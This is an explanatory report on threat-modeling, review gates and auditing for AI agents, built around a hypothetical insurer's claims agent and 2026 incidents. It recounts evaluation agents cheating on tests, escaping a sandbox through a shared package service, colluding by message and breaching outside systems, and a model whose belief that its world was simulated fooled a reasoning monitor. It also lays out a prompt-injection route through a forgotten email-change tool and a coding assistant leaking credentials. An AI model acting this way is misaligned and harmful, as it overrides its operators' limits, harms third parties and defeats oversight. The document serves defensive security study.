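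An organisation can measure its own reviewers instead of relying on students. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications (2026)* checks threat modeling results against deliberately vulnerable applications. Most earlier studies compared the results with a person's judgement, so a flaw the person missed could never count against the method. The insurer could build a practice agent with ten known flaws, write a threat model that covers six of them, and count how many of the other four each reviewer notices. Marking the answers takes some judgement, because a threat is more abstract than a flaw in finished software.

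### The claims agent at the gate

Suppose the insurer's team submits its document on a Monday and hopes to launch a week later. The document has three flaws that the reviewer doesn't know about.

| Check | What the reviewer did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Compared the model, instructions and wrapper release with the live settings | They match |
| Required parts | Went through the list of parts | None is missing |
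| Flows and permissions | Exported the tools from the live wrapper | **There are four tools, and the document describes three** |
| Tracing | Looked for a test report behind each of the 40 mitigations | 36 have one. Three concern the compromised supplier, and the team openly says that it hasn't run that test. **The $20,000 daily limit is marked "tested", but there is no report** |
| Mitigations | Retested the rule that refuses uncovered claims, and ten others at random | All worked |
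| Acceptance | Compared the signature with the company's policy | **The product manager signed for the head of claims, who was on holiday** |

The fourth tool changes a customer's registered email address. A developer added it during the pilot so that customers could correct typing errors, and then everyone forgot about it. It accepts any policy number, so a fraudster could hide an instruction in an attachment to replace a policyholder's address with the fraudster's own, and then ask about that person's claim. The database would release the medical details because the sender's address now matches, and the letter would go to the new address on file. The team tested 100 emails quoting other customers' claim numbers, but none of them tried to change an address first. The team also excluded corruption of policy records on the grounds that the agent could not write to them, but this tool lets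 it do so.

The random sample had little chance of finding the untested limit. Even a sample of ten drawn from all 40 mitigations would have had only a one-in-four chance of including it. Looking for a test report for every mitigation was certain to find it, and took an afternoon.

The reviewer sends the document back, with a reason for each request:

- **Remove the address tool, or analyse it.** It defeats the main protection against disclosure.
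- **Test the daily limit and attach the report.** The residual risk statement promises that an attacker could take no more than $20,000 a day in automatic payments, and nobody has shown that this is true.
- **Get the head of claims to decide once the other two are finished.** The company's policy gives this decision to nobody else, and the amount at stake may change.

On their own, the missing report and the wrong signature might have justified a conditional approval, with a clerk confirming every payment. But that check would not have covered the tool that changes addresses, because an address change isn't a payment.

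Nobody needs the tool any more, so the team removes it that afternoon. The next morning a tester sends the payment check 100 valid orders of $250 each. It should stop after 80 but lets all 100 through. The check runs as two copies to handle busy periods, and each copy counts only its own payments, so the agent could have paid out $40,000 in a day. The repair takes two days. The head of claims returns and accepts the risk, and the reviewer approves the launch on condition that a clerk confirms every payment until the payment check is on its own server and has passed the supplier test. If the team doesn't finish this within 60 days, the agent loses its permission to pay.

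### Independence, deadlines and the power to block

This review went well partly because the reviewer had nothing to lose by sending the document back. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors of AI developers disclose their financial relationships, that companies be prevented from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and that people wait before moving between industry and audit jobs in either direction.

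Most of this also works inside a company. The insurer can assign reviewers by rota so that the team can't ask for a lenient one. An engineer who helped design the payment check last spring shouldn't review it this autumn, and the reviewer's manager shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the launch. Brundage and colleagues also want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. An internal team needs the same opportunity, because a reviewer from outside the team will sometimes misread the diagram.

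The people who know the claims agent best are on the team, and an independent reviewer who has never worked with language models may check the login page carefully but miss the prompt injection. HITRUST recognises this problem in its guidance for assessors and asks that the assessment team as a whole, rather than each person, have the necessary expertise. If a team has never assessed an AI system, HITRUST suggests putting a letter on file about how the team made up for that, for example through training. A letter is a rather weak substitute for experience, so a small insurer might do better to pair its own reviewer with an outside specialist for the first few launches.

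Deadlines can damage a review as much as a conflict of interest, even if nobody puts pressure on the reviewer. If each mitigation takes two hours to test, testing 20 of them takes a working week. A reviewer who receives the document on Friday for a Monday launch can test about four, and the chance of catching at least one of four false claims falls from 95% to about 36%. The simplest remedy is a rule that the review period starts when the complete document arrives, so a late document delays the launch instead of shortening the review. The team can also ask for the quick checks weeks earlier. For example, the reviewer could have found the address tool as soon as the wrapper existed.

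Some launches can't wait. If the old claims system fails, the insurer may reasonably decide that deploying an agent with an incomplete review is better than leaving customers unpaid. A waiver lets a system go live without passing a check. This is riskier than it may appear because, unlike someone who accepts a residual risk, the person who waives a check doesn't know even roughly what the risk is. If the insurer had waived the check on data flows, the head of claims would have accepted the risk of losing money and also a risk nobody had described, that medical records would leak.

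A waiver should therefore state which check the team skipped, why the launch couldn't wait, what limits the damage in the meantime, who approved the waiver and when it ends. The approver should be senior to both the team and the reviewer, and should be accountable for the possible losses. It works best if the waiver expires automatically, for example by removing the agent's permission to make payments after 60 days, because a date that only triggers a reminder is easy to extend. The insurer should also track how many launches receive waivers. One in 20 might be reasonable for emergencies, but one in three would mean that teams can treat the review as optional.

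Reviewing the document has little effect if the team can launch without the reviewer's approval. The insurer can enforce the gate by having a separate group hold the agent's live payment credentials and release them only after approval. A reasonable argument against giving the reviewer an absolute veto is that a reviewer who gets blamed for incidents but never for delays will tend to refuse too much. The usual compromise is an appeal to a named executive, who can overrule the reviewer in writing, with the reviewer's objection attached. I think this is better than a veto, as long as overruling is uncomfortable enough to be rare.

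### Auditing the developers of frontier models

An internal reviewer may not be enough for a developer of frontier models, because its threat models cover harm to people outside the company and much of the evidence is confidential. Brundage and colleagues propose that outside experts with secure access to this evidence verify developers' safety and security claims. They describe four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

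At the first level, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the best of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI generally. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company, including those from models it uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues set this as the near-term goal for the leading developers. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything significant.

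For the blackout threat model, an auditor at the first level could recalculate the $18 million and read the developer's report on how many attackers got past the safeguards. At the second, the auditor might also see the raw test logs, interview the testers and ask why the team settled on ten extra attempts a year. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out that the developer ran the test three times and handed over the best result. Even then, the threat model could be incomplete, because an honest developer might have overlooked an entire path to a blackout.

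Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the conditions each finding depends on, and want the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold, because a change to the model or the software around it can make a conclusion misleading within days. The insurer could add a line to every approval listing its conditions and saying that it lapses if they no longer hold.

The proposal has many contributors from well-known institutions, but not all of them endorsed every part of it. Several work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from a large market for audits. Their argument against relying on companies to check their own work still seems sound. It is less clear whether there are enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the field rapidly without losing quality among the most urgent challenges.

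The governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the act requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party for an annual compliance audit, the first such mandate in the US. The audit requirement starts in 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose their safety practices but do not require audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move beyond transparency to external verification.

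The audit examines the developer's own frontier AI framework. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address areas including catastrophic risk assessment, mitigations, cybersecurity, internal governance and risks from the company's internal use of its models. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill, says auditors must evaluate whether the company complies with its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The company then publishes a summary and gives regulators a redacted version.

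How much annual audits achieve will depend on how precisely developers word their frameworks. A developer that promises to assess "severe" risks "where appropriate" could pass a compliance audit fairly easily, and SaferAI found a lot of wording like that. A developer with precise thresholds gives its auditor far more to find fault with. Companies could therefore write vaguer frameworks to pass their audits, much as a team can write a vaguer threat model to pass a strict review gate. Auditors could resist this by treating a commitment that nobody can test as a "material gap", if the law allows them to read that phrase so broadly. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors judge companies against industry best practice, using criteria that the auditors define.

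SB 315 doesn't require the insurer to audit its claims agent, but the insurer may still benefit from the audit summaries. They will be better evidence than the developer's word for some of the statements its threat model document relies on. The insurer should check what an audit covered before citing it, as it should with the developer's own findings.

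## How approved threat models turn out wrong and when to reopen them

The insurer's reviewer approved one version of the claims agent with one set of tools. Within a year, the developer will probably have released several new models, and someone in the claims department will have asked for another tool. The threat model may also contain a mistake the reviewer missed.

An approved threat model can turn out wrong because the team left out a threat actor, relied on an untested assumption, drew the boundary around the wrong system, copied text from a template, or let the document fall behind as the system changed. Two sets of incidents in 2026 illustrate most of these failures. OpenAI and Anthropic have described what they assumed and what they changed, but their reports don't reproduce a threat model for the test environments involved, so linking the incidents to particular failures is partly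 inference.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic assumed

To measure how well a model can attack computers, OpenAI and Anthropic switch off some of its safeguards and run it in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be isolated. According to OpenAI's technical report, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began in one of these sandboxes, when agents tried to cheat on the test. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models in six of those runs had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, which had happened in January.

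| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the company assumed | Agents could get software packages from a shared internal service without reaching the internet or one another | An outside partner's test environment had no internet access |
| What proved false | The service had unknown flaws that gave agents a way out, and agents could use it to exchange messages | A misconfiguration had left the environment connected to the internet |
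| What happened | Agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems and downloaded four private code repositories | Models attacked real systems, and in one incident reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
| What the company changed | It removed the service from that environment, added separate layers of network control and expanded its monitoring | It asked partners to verify isolation before every evaluation, state the limits in the prompt and monitor runs in real time |

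### A missing threat actor

OpenAI expected that a model might make network connections it shouldn't, and its network controls addressed that risk, but it seems not to have planned for a group of agents working together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI now advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need constant human direction. A reviewer should be suspicious of a threat model that analyses one agent when the live system runs many that share a service.

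Anthropic writes that a test with only fictional targets may appear low-risk because nothing inside it is real, and that the company needs to change how it models such threats. A team that began by listing the assets inside the sandbox would have found little to protect, and could easily have stopped there without listing the model as a possible threat to people outside.

Companies can also overlook agents that belong to other people. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) describes an AI agent that took customer records from an internal sales tool at WorkOS, a software company. A researcher later explained that the agent had left a test sandbox and that the contact with WorkOS was unintended. The insurer's list of actors should include policyholders' own AI assistants, because one might resubmit a rejected claim fifty times in different words without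 its owner knowing.

Agents seem most likely to go beyond their task when they can't complete it. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 outside targets after it failed to reach its fictional target. A reviewer can therefore ask for a test of what the claims agent does when it can't do its job, for instance when the policy database is down.

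### An assumption nobody tested

Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner for the open internet connection. Neither company knew about it until July, although the earliest known incident dates from January. In a threat model, the warning sign would have been an assumption with no test result and no named person to confirm it. Such assumptions are especially likely when two companies share a system, since each may suppose the other has checked.

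The wording of an assumption can also make the damage worse. The prompt stated that the models had no internet access, which encouraged them to treat real systems as part of the exercise. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks partners to write such limits as instructions. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still makes sense if the statement "You do not have internet access" turns out to be false.

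A reviewer should also check whether several mitigations depend on the same assumption, because they can then fail for the same reason. Anthropic found that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It later tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after a run, and found that the monitor would have missed the incident involving its Mythos 5 model. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted that conclusion. A clerk who sees only the agent's summary could be misled in the same way.

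### A boundary around the wrong system

In April 2026, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. But Anthropic acknowledges that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The July incidents happened on a partner's infrastructure, where Anthropic's network controls didn't apply. A reviewer might have noticed that the diagram covered only Anthropic's network, although its models also ran elsewhere.

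OpenAI's boundary had a different problem. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could all reach the package service, and many used the same login for it. METR understands that the service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. On a data flow diagram, the service would appear as one component with arrows to every supposedly isolated box. The insurer's reviewer could look for the same pattern in the software that converts attachments, which handles every customer's documents.

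An investigation can also set its scope wrongly. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident occurred in that set. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A team that reopens a threat model after an incident should therefore ask whether it has looked everywhere the same mistake could have occurred.

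### Text copied from a template

None of these reports lists copied text as a cause. The closest example is the statement about internet access. Anthropic says that most of its cyber evaluations run without a connection and that it tells the model so. So the same statement was true in most tests but false in these, though Anthropic doesn't say that anyone copied it.

Copying is easiest when a company builds a second system that resembles its first. Suppose the insurer's travel team starts from the claims agent's document and keeps the sentence "The payment check refuses any claim that the policy doesn't cover." Travel claims go through a different payment system, which has no such check. The sentence is specific and looks convincing, but the test report behind it is for the claims agent.

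A reviewer can look for tests dated before the system existed, or for listed tools that don't appear in the live settings. Another quick check is to replace the product's name in a sentence with another product's. If the sentence would still be true, it probably contains little information specific to this system. Software can highlight passages that match an earlier document. Matching definitions are harmless, but matching assumptions and test results need an explanation.

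Templates are still useful, and developers in the email-system study asked for them. They work best when they supply the questions and leave the answers blank.

### A document left behind by changes

OpenAI writes that it is not enough to establish security guarantees once, because several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks can create gaps. A new model can also create a gap, even if the network stays the same. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had trained during a period when agents could exchange messages through the package service. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the model more likely to use the service for messages again. A threat model that was accurate for the previous model could therefore have been wrong for this one.

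TechRadar's *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* describes a more ordinary case, in which an engineer asked a company's coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to a file that held the access token it needed, along with production passwords and credentials for the personnel system. In ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an external AI service. It was then given a fresh copy of the project without that file, so it retrieved all the settings stored on the computer, which exposed more passwords.

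The account comes from NordLayer, a security company whose own tool found the leak, and it doesn't show that any outsider used the passwords. But the leak happened without anyone attacking the assistant. A reviewer could have seen the first problem by comparing everything in the file with the one token the job needed. The second problem came from copying a project without one file, which few people would think to report as a change to an AI system.

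### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

An incident, even one that does no lasting harm, is often the best evidence that an approved threat model is wrong. OpenAI's staff had several such warnings.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using the package service to exchange messages, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI describes no response |
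| 27 June | An alert, which responders traced to a cyber evaluation whose agents were using the service for messages and to reach other parts of the network | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | An outage, and evidence that agents had gained administrator control of the service | They took the service offline, then fixed the known weaknesses and restricted its use |
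| 7 July | | They resumed cyber evaluations |

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again by exploiting a different flaw in the package service. OpenAI had repaired the flaws it knew about, but it still assumed that agents could safely use the service. A team with a written threat model should have struck out that assumption by 5 July and reconsidered every protection that depended on it.

The warnings also failed to reach the right people. Responders identified the message exchange in June, but OpenAI says its significance was not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts, with hindsight, that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. METR's investigation focused mostly on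 7 to 13 July, so outsiders largely depend on OpenAI for the earlier history.

### Events that should reopen the document

Each approval should come with a list of events that reopen the document. Software can detect some of them.

| Event | What the team rechecks | Can software detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Tests that depend on the model's behaviour | Yes, if the version name changes. Otherwise only repeated tests can reveal it |
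| New tool or permission | The permissions, the diagram and the excluded risks | Yes, by comparing the live settings with the approved list |
| New data source | Trust boundaries and who writes the text | Partly. It can detect a new connection, but may miss a new kind of sender using the same inbox |
| Incident or near miss | Every assumption that the event contradicts | Partly. It can raise an alert, but a person has to work out what the event disproves |
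| Newly published attack | Threats that could follow the same path | Partly. It can match security notices to a list of components, but may not recognise a new technique |
| New findings about the underlying model | Exclusions that rely on the old findings | Rarely. Someone usually has to read them |

The insurer could compare its live settings with the approved list every night, which would have caught the forgotten address tool months before the review. If the comparison finds an unapproved tool, the wrapper can disable it until someone reviews it. This is safer than sending an email alert, which may go unread.

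The team needs a rule for deciding when a new model version's test results have become worse. The approved model followed hidden instructions in 4 of 300 invoices. If the new model follows them in 6, the difference could easily be chance. Suppose the insurer reopens the prompt injection entry when the new model follows them in at least 9. If the true rate is still 4 in 300, the insurer would reopen the entry unnecessarily about 2% of the time. If the rate has tripled, it would reopen the entry about 85% of the time. The team should also add new attacks to the test, since a model can improve on the old invoices while becoming more vulnerable to other attacks.

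A published attack can justify reopening a threat model document before anyone has used that attack against the company. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that weaknesses in Salesforce's business agents exposed customer data to attackers through prompt injection. Even if the insurer doesn't use Salesforce, it should check whether its own agent has a similar way to send data out.

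Findings about the underlying model can change even when nothing in the insurer's system does. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk rating for two of its four threat models, though neither went above "low". Anthropic revised one of those ratings retroactively because of the gap in its bioweapon filters. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A deployer that copied an old rating into its document needs to check whether any exclusion depended on it.

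Reopening a document shouldn't require rewriting all of it. The claims team linked each assumption to the threats it affects, so it can usually recheck a few entries and leave the rest. Regular reviews, such as HITRUST's every six months, are still useful for catching gradual changes that don't trigger any of these events.

### When the claims agent gains email

Suppose the claims department wants the agent to answer customers in its own words and to ask garages about repairs. Giving the agent email would invalidate several parts of the approved threat model, though the change may look small because the agent already sends approved letters.

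| Approved entry | What changes |
|---|---|
| Letters go only to the address on file | The agent can choose any recipient |
| The team excluded help with weapons and harmful manipulation because letters contain no free text | Both exclusions lapse, and the team must check the developer's safeguards |
| Outsiders' text arrives with claims | Garages and anyone else the agent writes to can now send replies |
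| The residual risk covers payments, forged invoices and a compromised supplier | Someone could make the agent send fraudulent messages from the insurer's real address |

In the most serious new threat, an honest customer forwards an invoice that someone else wrote, which contains a hidden instruction to email the customer's file to a stranger. The database correctly releases the record because the request comes from the customer's registered address. The agent, which previously could only have sent a letter to the customer, can now email the medical details to the stranger. The earlier test used other people's claim numbers, so it did not cover this attack.

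The Romanian article *Un fișier-capcană poate determina agenții AI să divulge datele firmei* (Financiarul) says that access to files and access to email can each seem justified separately but together create a way to leak data. A yes-or-no rule such as Meta's Rule of Two may miss this change. The claims agent already had all three properties in the rule, so the result is the same after the change, although the agent could now disclose far more.

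The safest version of the feature would let the model write the message but have ordinary code fill in the customer's address from the file. A clerk could approve messages to garages, and a daily limit would restrict the size of any mass mailing. The team would then test forwarded invoices with hidden instructions and ask the head of claims to accept the new residual risk. It wouldn't need to repeat the analysis of split invoices or faint receipts, because email doesn't affect how the payment check works.

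### Whether a better document would have been enough

Anthropic's incidents mainly lacked a test. If Anthropic and its partner had each written a careful threat model, both would probably have recorded in good faith that the environment had no internet access. Trying to open a public web page from inside the sandbox would have shown this was false. A document would have helped if its format had required a test result beside each assumption and someone had repeated the test whenever the configuration changed. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if its partner's environments had been isolated as intended.

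Anthropic also needed better tests of the models themselves. It had never tested them on a cyber exercise with conflicting evidence about whether the targets were real and no solution within the exercise's scope. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. If the threat model had covered what happens when the target is unreachable, Anthropic might have run this test earlier, though that case is much easier to think of after the incidents.

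OpenAI's case is harder to judge. Nobody knew about the flaws in the package service, so a routine scan for known problems would not have found them. OpenAI's own agents did find them, so a test in which the same model tried to escape under supervision might have found them too. But even without knowing about a particular flaw, OpenAI could have seen that every sandbox depended on one shared service. A good threat model could have identified that dependency and led the company to isolate or remove the service.

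By July, though, a lack of information was no longer the main problem, since some staff knew that agents were misusing the service and the evaluations resumed anyway. A better document would probably have made a difference only if reopening it also suspended permission to run the tests. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, for an incident it had already studied.

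The coding assistant is the clearest example of a failure that a better document could have prevented. The assistant would have passed a test of whether it could review software changes, because it could do that while leaking passwords. A short list of what it needed and what it could read would have exposed the problem, and the company could have fixed it by putting the one necessary token in a separate file.

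## When a full threat model is more than a low-risk system needs

Many AI systems need little more than a short permissions list, like the one that could have exposed the coding assistant's leak. Suppose the insurer's press office wants a tool that posts summaries of other companies' public press releases on an internal web page. If every system required a full threat model, the press office would have to produce the same document as the claims team, with trust boundaries, tested mitigations and an executive's signature, before anyone could use the tool.

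It is reasonable to require a full threat model for every system, because nobody can then argue about which systems the rule covers. A team also often can't tell that a system is harmless until it has checked. One developer in the survey by Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and admitted that the team would not have noticed on its own how data could leak through cloud services. But this is only a reason for every team to check its system for threats, and half an hour is often enough for that.

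### What the document costs

Estimates of how long a manual threat model takes range from hours or days (Grofsky, 2025) to weeks or months (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025, in *Auspex*). Both estimates come from people introducing tools meant to save this time, and neither was measured. They may also refer to different things, since 40 hours of work can take two months if people have to wait for meetings. An organisation can get a better figure by timing its next five threat models.

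Suppose a full document takes 40 hours at $120 an hour, or $4,800. It pays for itself within a year if

chance of a loss that year × size of the loss × share of the loss it prevents > $4,800

The other figures in this table are invented too.

| | Press-release tool | Claims agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious loss in a year | 1% | 5% |
| Size of the loss | $20,000 | $2 million |
| Expected loss per year | $200 | $100,000 |
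| Saving if the document cuts losses by a fifth | $40 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the document | $4,800 | $4,800 |

The claims agent's document saves four times its cost in the first year, and would need to cut losses by only 5% to break even. The press-release tool's document would take 24 years to pay for itself even if it prevented every loss.

The 1% is a guess, but the document would cost more than it saves at any probability. Even if the tool were certain to cause a $20,000 loss every year, cutting that loss by a fifth would save $4,000, less than the document's $4,800 cost. The conclusion depends mainly on the size of the worst loss, which a team can usually estimate from what the system can access.

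The document's $4,800 cost doesn't include the reviewer's time. Suppose the insurer has one security reviewer with 1,500 hours a year for reviews, and its staff propose 100 new AI systems a year. If each full review takes 40 hours, the reviewer can finish 37 and the other 63 have to wait. The claims agent could easily end up waiting while the reviewer works on the press-release tool. If the press-release tool would save its users 10 hours a week at $60 an hour, an eight-week delay would cost another $4,800.

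Hiring more reviewers may be difficult. Grofsky cites an estimate of about 600,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs in the US, though this covers all security work and doesn't measure how many people could review an AI agent. He also cites a 2023 report in which only 10% of IT leaders felt confident that their threat modeling covered most of their applications. If that is close to typical, few organisations could suddenly produce a full threat model for every small AI tool.

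A team that faces a two-month wait for a harmless tool may copy the claims agent's threat model and change the names. Or its members may paste the press releases into a public chatbot from their own accounts. The second is worse for the insurer, because it no longer knows there is anything to review, and people who begin with press releases may later paste in customers' letters.

### Why the arithmetic fails for catastrophes

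The calculation works for the press-release tool because the insurer would bear most of the loss and could easily afford it, but neither is true of a catastrophe.

Suppose a biotechnology company worth $50 million connects a language model to an automated laboratory, and there is a one in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that costs other people $2 billion. The expected harm is $200,000 a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $5,000. A threat model that cut the risk by a fifth would reduce the expected harm by $40,000 a year but save the company only $1,000, so a company that considered only its own costs would skip the document.

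The company also has no good way to check the one-in-10,000 figure. If it is right, the chance of ten years without an accident is 99.9%. If the true risk is ten times higher, the chance is still 99%. The company can therefore learn almost nothing from a clean record about which figure is correct.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 million also has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $50,000. The company could survive losing $50,000 every year, but losing $50 million once would end it.

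A system that meets one of the organisation's criteria for catastrophic risk should therefore get a full document whatever the calculation says.

### Three tiers

A risk tier is a group of systems that need the same depth of documentation and review. The insurer could sort its systems into tiers by answering these questions in order and stopping at the first "yes". As with its risk criteria, planned safeguards don't count.

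1. Does the system meet a criterion for catastrophic risk, or could one failure cost more than $500,000? If so, it is in the high tier.
2. Does it read text from outsiders, and also either hold sensitive data or act without a person approving each action? If so, it is in the high tier.
3. Does it read confidential data or act without approval, or could one failure cost more than $25,000? If so, it is in the middle tier.

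Everything else is in the low tier.

| Tier | Document | Reviewer's time | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | One page | 30 minutes | The press-release tool |
| Middle | About five pages: a diagram, the permissions, and the five worst threats with a test for each | 8 hours | A tool that answers employees' questions from confidential manuals |
| High | The full document | 40 hours | The claims agent |

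If 70 of the 100 new systems are in the low tier, 22 in the middle tier and 8 in the high tier, the reviews take 531 hours instead of 4,000. One reviewer can do that and still have time to check whether teams chose the right tier.

The low-tier page costs about $120, for half an hour each of the team's and the reviewer's time. That is more than half of the press-release tool's expected loss, so the page is hard to justify for that tool alone. It mostly pays for itself by finding systems that look harmless but aren't. Suppose one in 50 systems with a low-tier page turns out to carry as much risk as the claims agent. A full document for that system would cost $4,800 and save $20,000, a net gain of $15,200, or $304 for each of the 50 pages.

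### The press-release tool on one page

A finished page might look like this.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is it, and who can switch it off? | The press-release summariser. The head of the press office can switch it off. |
| What does it do? | Each morning it fetches press releases from 40 listed company websites and puts a summary of each on an internal page. |
| Who writes what the model reads? | Outsiders: the companies' press officers, or anyone who breaks into their websites |
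| What data can it reach? | Public press releases only. The reviewer confirmed this from its account settings. |
| What can it do? | Write to one internal page. It cannot send messages, run code or open other addresses. |
| What if its data leaked? | No harm, because the data is already public |
| What if a summary is wrong? | The press office might repeat a false claim in its newsletter to brokers. Correcting it could cost up to $20,000. |
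| What if it stops working? | Staff read the press releases themselves. |
| What is the main threat? | Hidden text in a press release makes the model write a false summary or add a malicious link. |
| What limits the damage? | The page shows the model's text without working links, and ordinary code adds a link to the original. Staff read the original before quoting it. |
| Could it contribute to a catastrophe? | No. It has no tools beyond those listed, and nobody can ask it questions. |
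| Tier | Low |
| What would reopen this page? | New data, tools or recipients, or staff quoting summaries without reading the originals |
| Approval | Security reviewer, 3 March. It expires in 12 months. |

The press-release tool reads text written by strangers, so it meets the insurer's criterion for prompt injection, just as the claims agent does. The page has two lines on this risk, which are about how little the model could do if hidden instructions fooled it, not about whether it would resist them.

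The answers about data and permissions are the most useful because the reviewer can compare them with the live settings in a few minutes. A page that said only "low risk, public data, no concerns" would save the team perhaps 20 minutes but give the reviewer nothing to check.

### How existing schemes sort systems

Cisco's *Risk Triage and Prototyping in Information Security Engagements* explains that the company created its own model because existing methods took hours, days or even months, and its staff needed one that took minutes.

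Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* is a good model for the low-tier page. A security analyst meets the service's owner, defined as the person who would decide to turn the service off during an incident. They spend about a minute on names, five minutes on how the service works, five to ten on its data, five to ten on threat scenarios and five on recommendations. Mozilla counts a first meeting of more than 60 minutes as a failure. If people start discussing how to prevent a problem, the analyst brings them back to how bad the problem could be.

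The participants rate the damage that would result if the data became public, was wrong or was unavailable. Mainstream news coverage counts as "maximum" impact, coverage in the technical press as "high", and complaints from users as "medium". If any rating is high or maximum, the analyst proposes a fuller threat model and a penetration test. The insurer's claims agent would qualify for both, since a leak of medical records would probably make the news.

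Mozilla spends little of the meeting on likelihood, which its *Assessing Security Risk* describes as hard to assess and quick to change. The document describes impact as fairly stable unless a team redesigns the service, adds a large feature or gives it new kinds of data. Impact is therefore a better basis for a tier, which shouldn't change every time someone discovers a new attack.

An organisation that copies the form for AI systems should add questions about who writes the text that the model reads and what the model can do without approval. It should also apply its criteria for catastrophic risk separately. Mozilla excludes overly unrealistic scenarios, such as an asteroid strike or simultaneous fires at four data centres. This keeps the meeting short, but a team might also dismiss an AI-assisted blackout as unrealistic.

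The US federal government sorts AI uses into two classes. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to treat an AI use as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies have to test high-impact systems before deployment and write an impact assessment. An agent that decides whether to pay someone's federal benefits would probably be high-impact, and a tool that summarises press releases wouldn't. But an agent that reads email from strangers and can reach an agency's internal files could also fall outside the category if it makes no decisions about people.

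An organisation can't use the EU AI Act's risk classes in place of security tiers, because those classes are about harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act bans some uses, puts heavy duties on "high-risk" ones, requires transparency from others and leaves most systems largely alone. Its high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but doesn't name the payment of claims, so the insurer's claims agent may fall outside the high-risk class even though it could lose $2 million. A tool that ranks job applicants would generally be high-risk even if no outsider could attack it.

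Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, criticise the Act for a different reason. They argue that its broad classes leave no room for finer distinctions, and propose a numerical score instead. They drew on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents to define 29 groups of vulnerabilities, and the score for each vulnerability has five layers:

- likelihood multiplied by impact, with extra weight for severe outcomes
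- adjustments for context and governance, matched to rules such as the AI Act
- technical exposure, for example to attacks or to changes in the data
- adjustments for where the system runs and what risk remains
- a simulation that varies the inputs to estimate how bad rare outcomes could be

The simulation improves on a single expected loss because it shows the worst results, but it covers only the events and ranges that people give it. The incident records show how systems have failed, but not how many similar systems ran without failing, so they can't supply a failure rate.

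A score like this is more useful for ranking threats inside a full document than for deciding who has to write one. To score each vulnerability, the press office would have to do much of the analysis that the low tier is supposed to spare it. An organisation with only three kinds of document also doesn't need to distinguish a system that scores 41 from one that scores 43.

### Keeping systems in the right tier

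A tier system rewards teams for making their systems look harmless, because a team that moves from the high tier to the low one saves nearly 40 hours of writing and a long review. Some teams will understate the risk on purpose, and others will underestimate it because they like their system.

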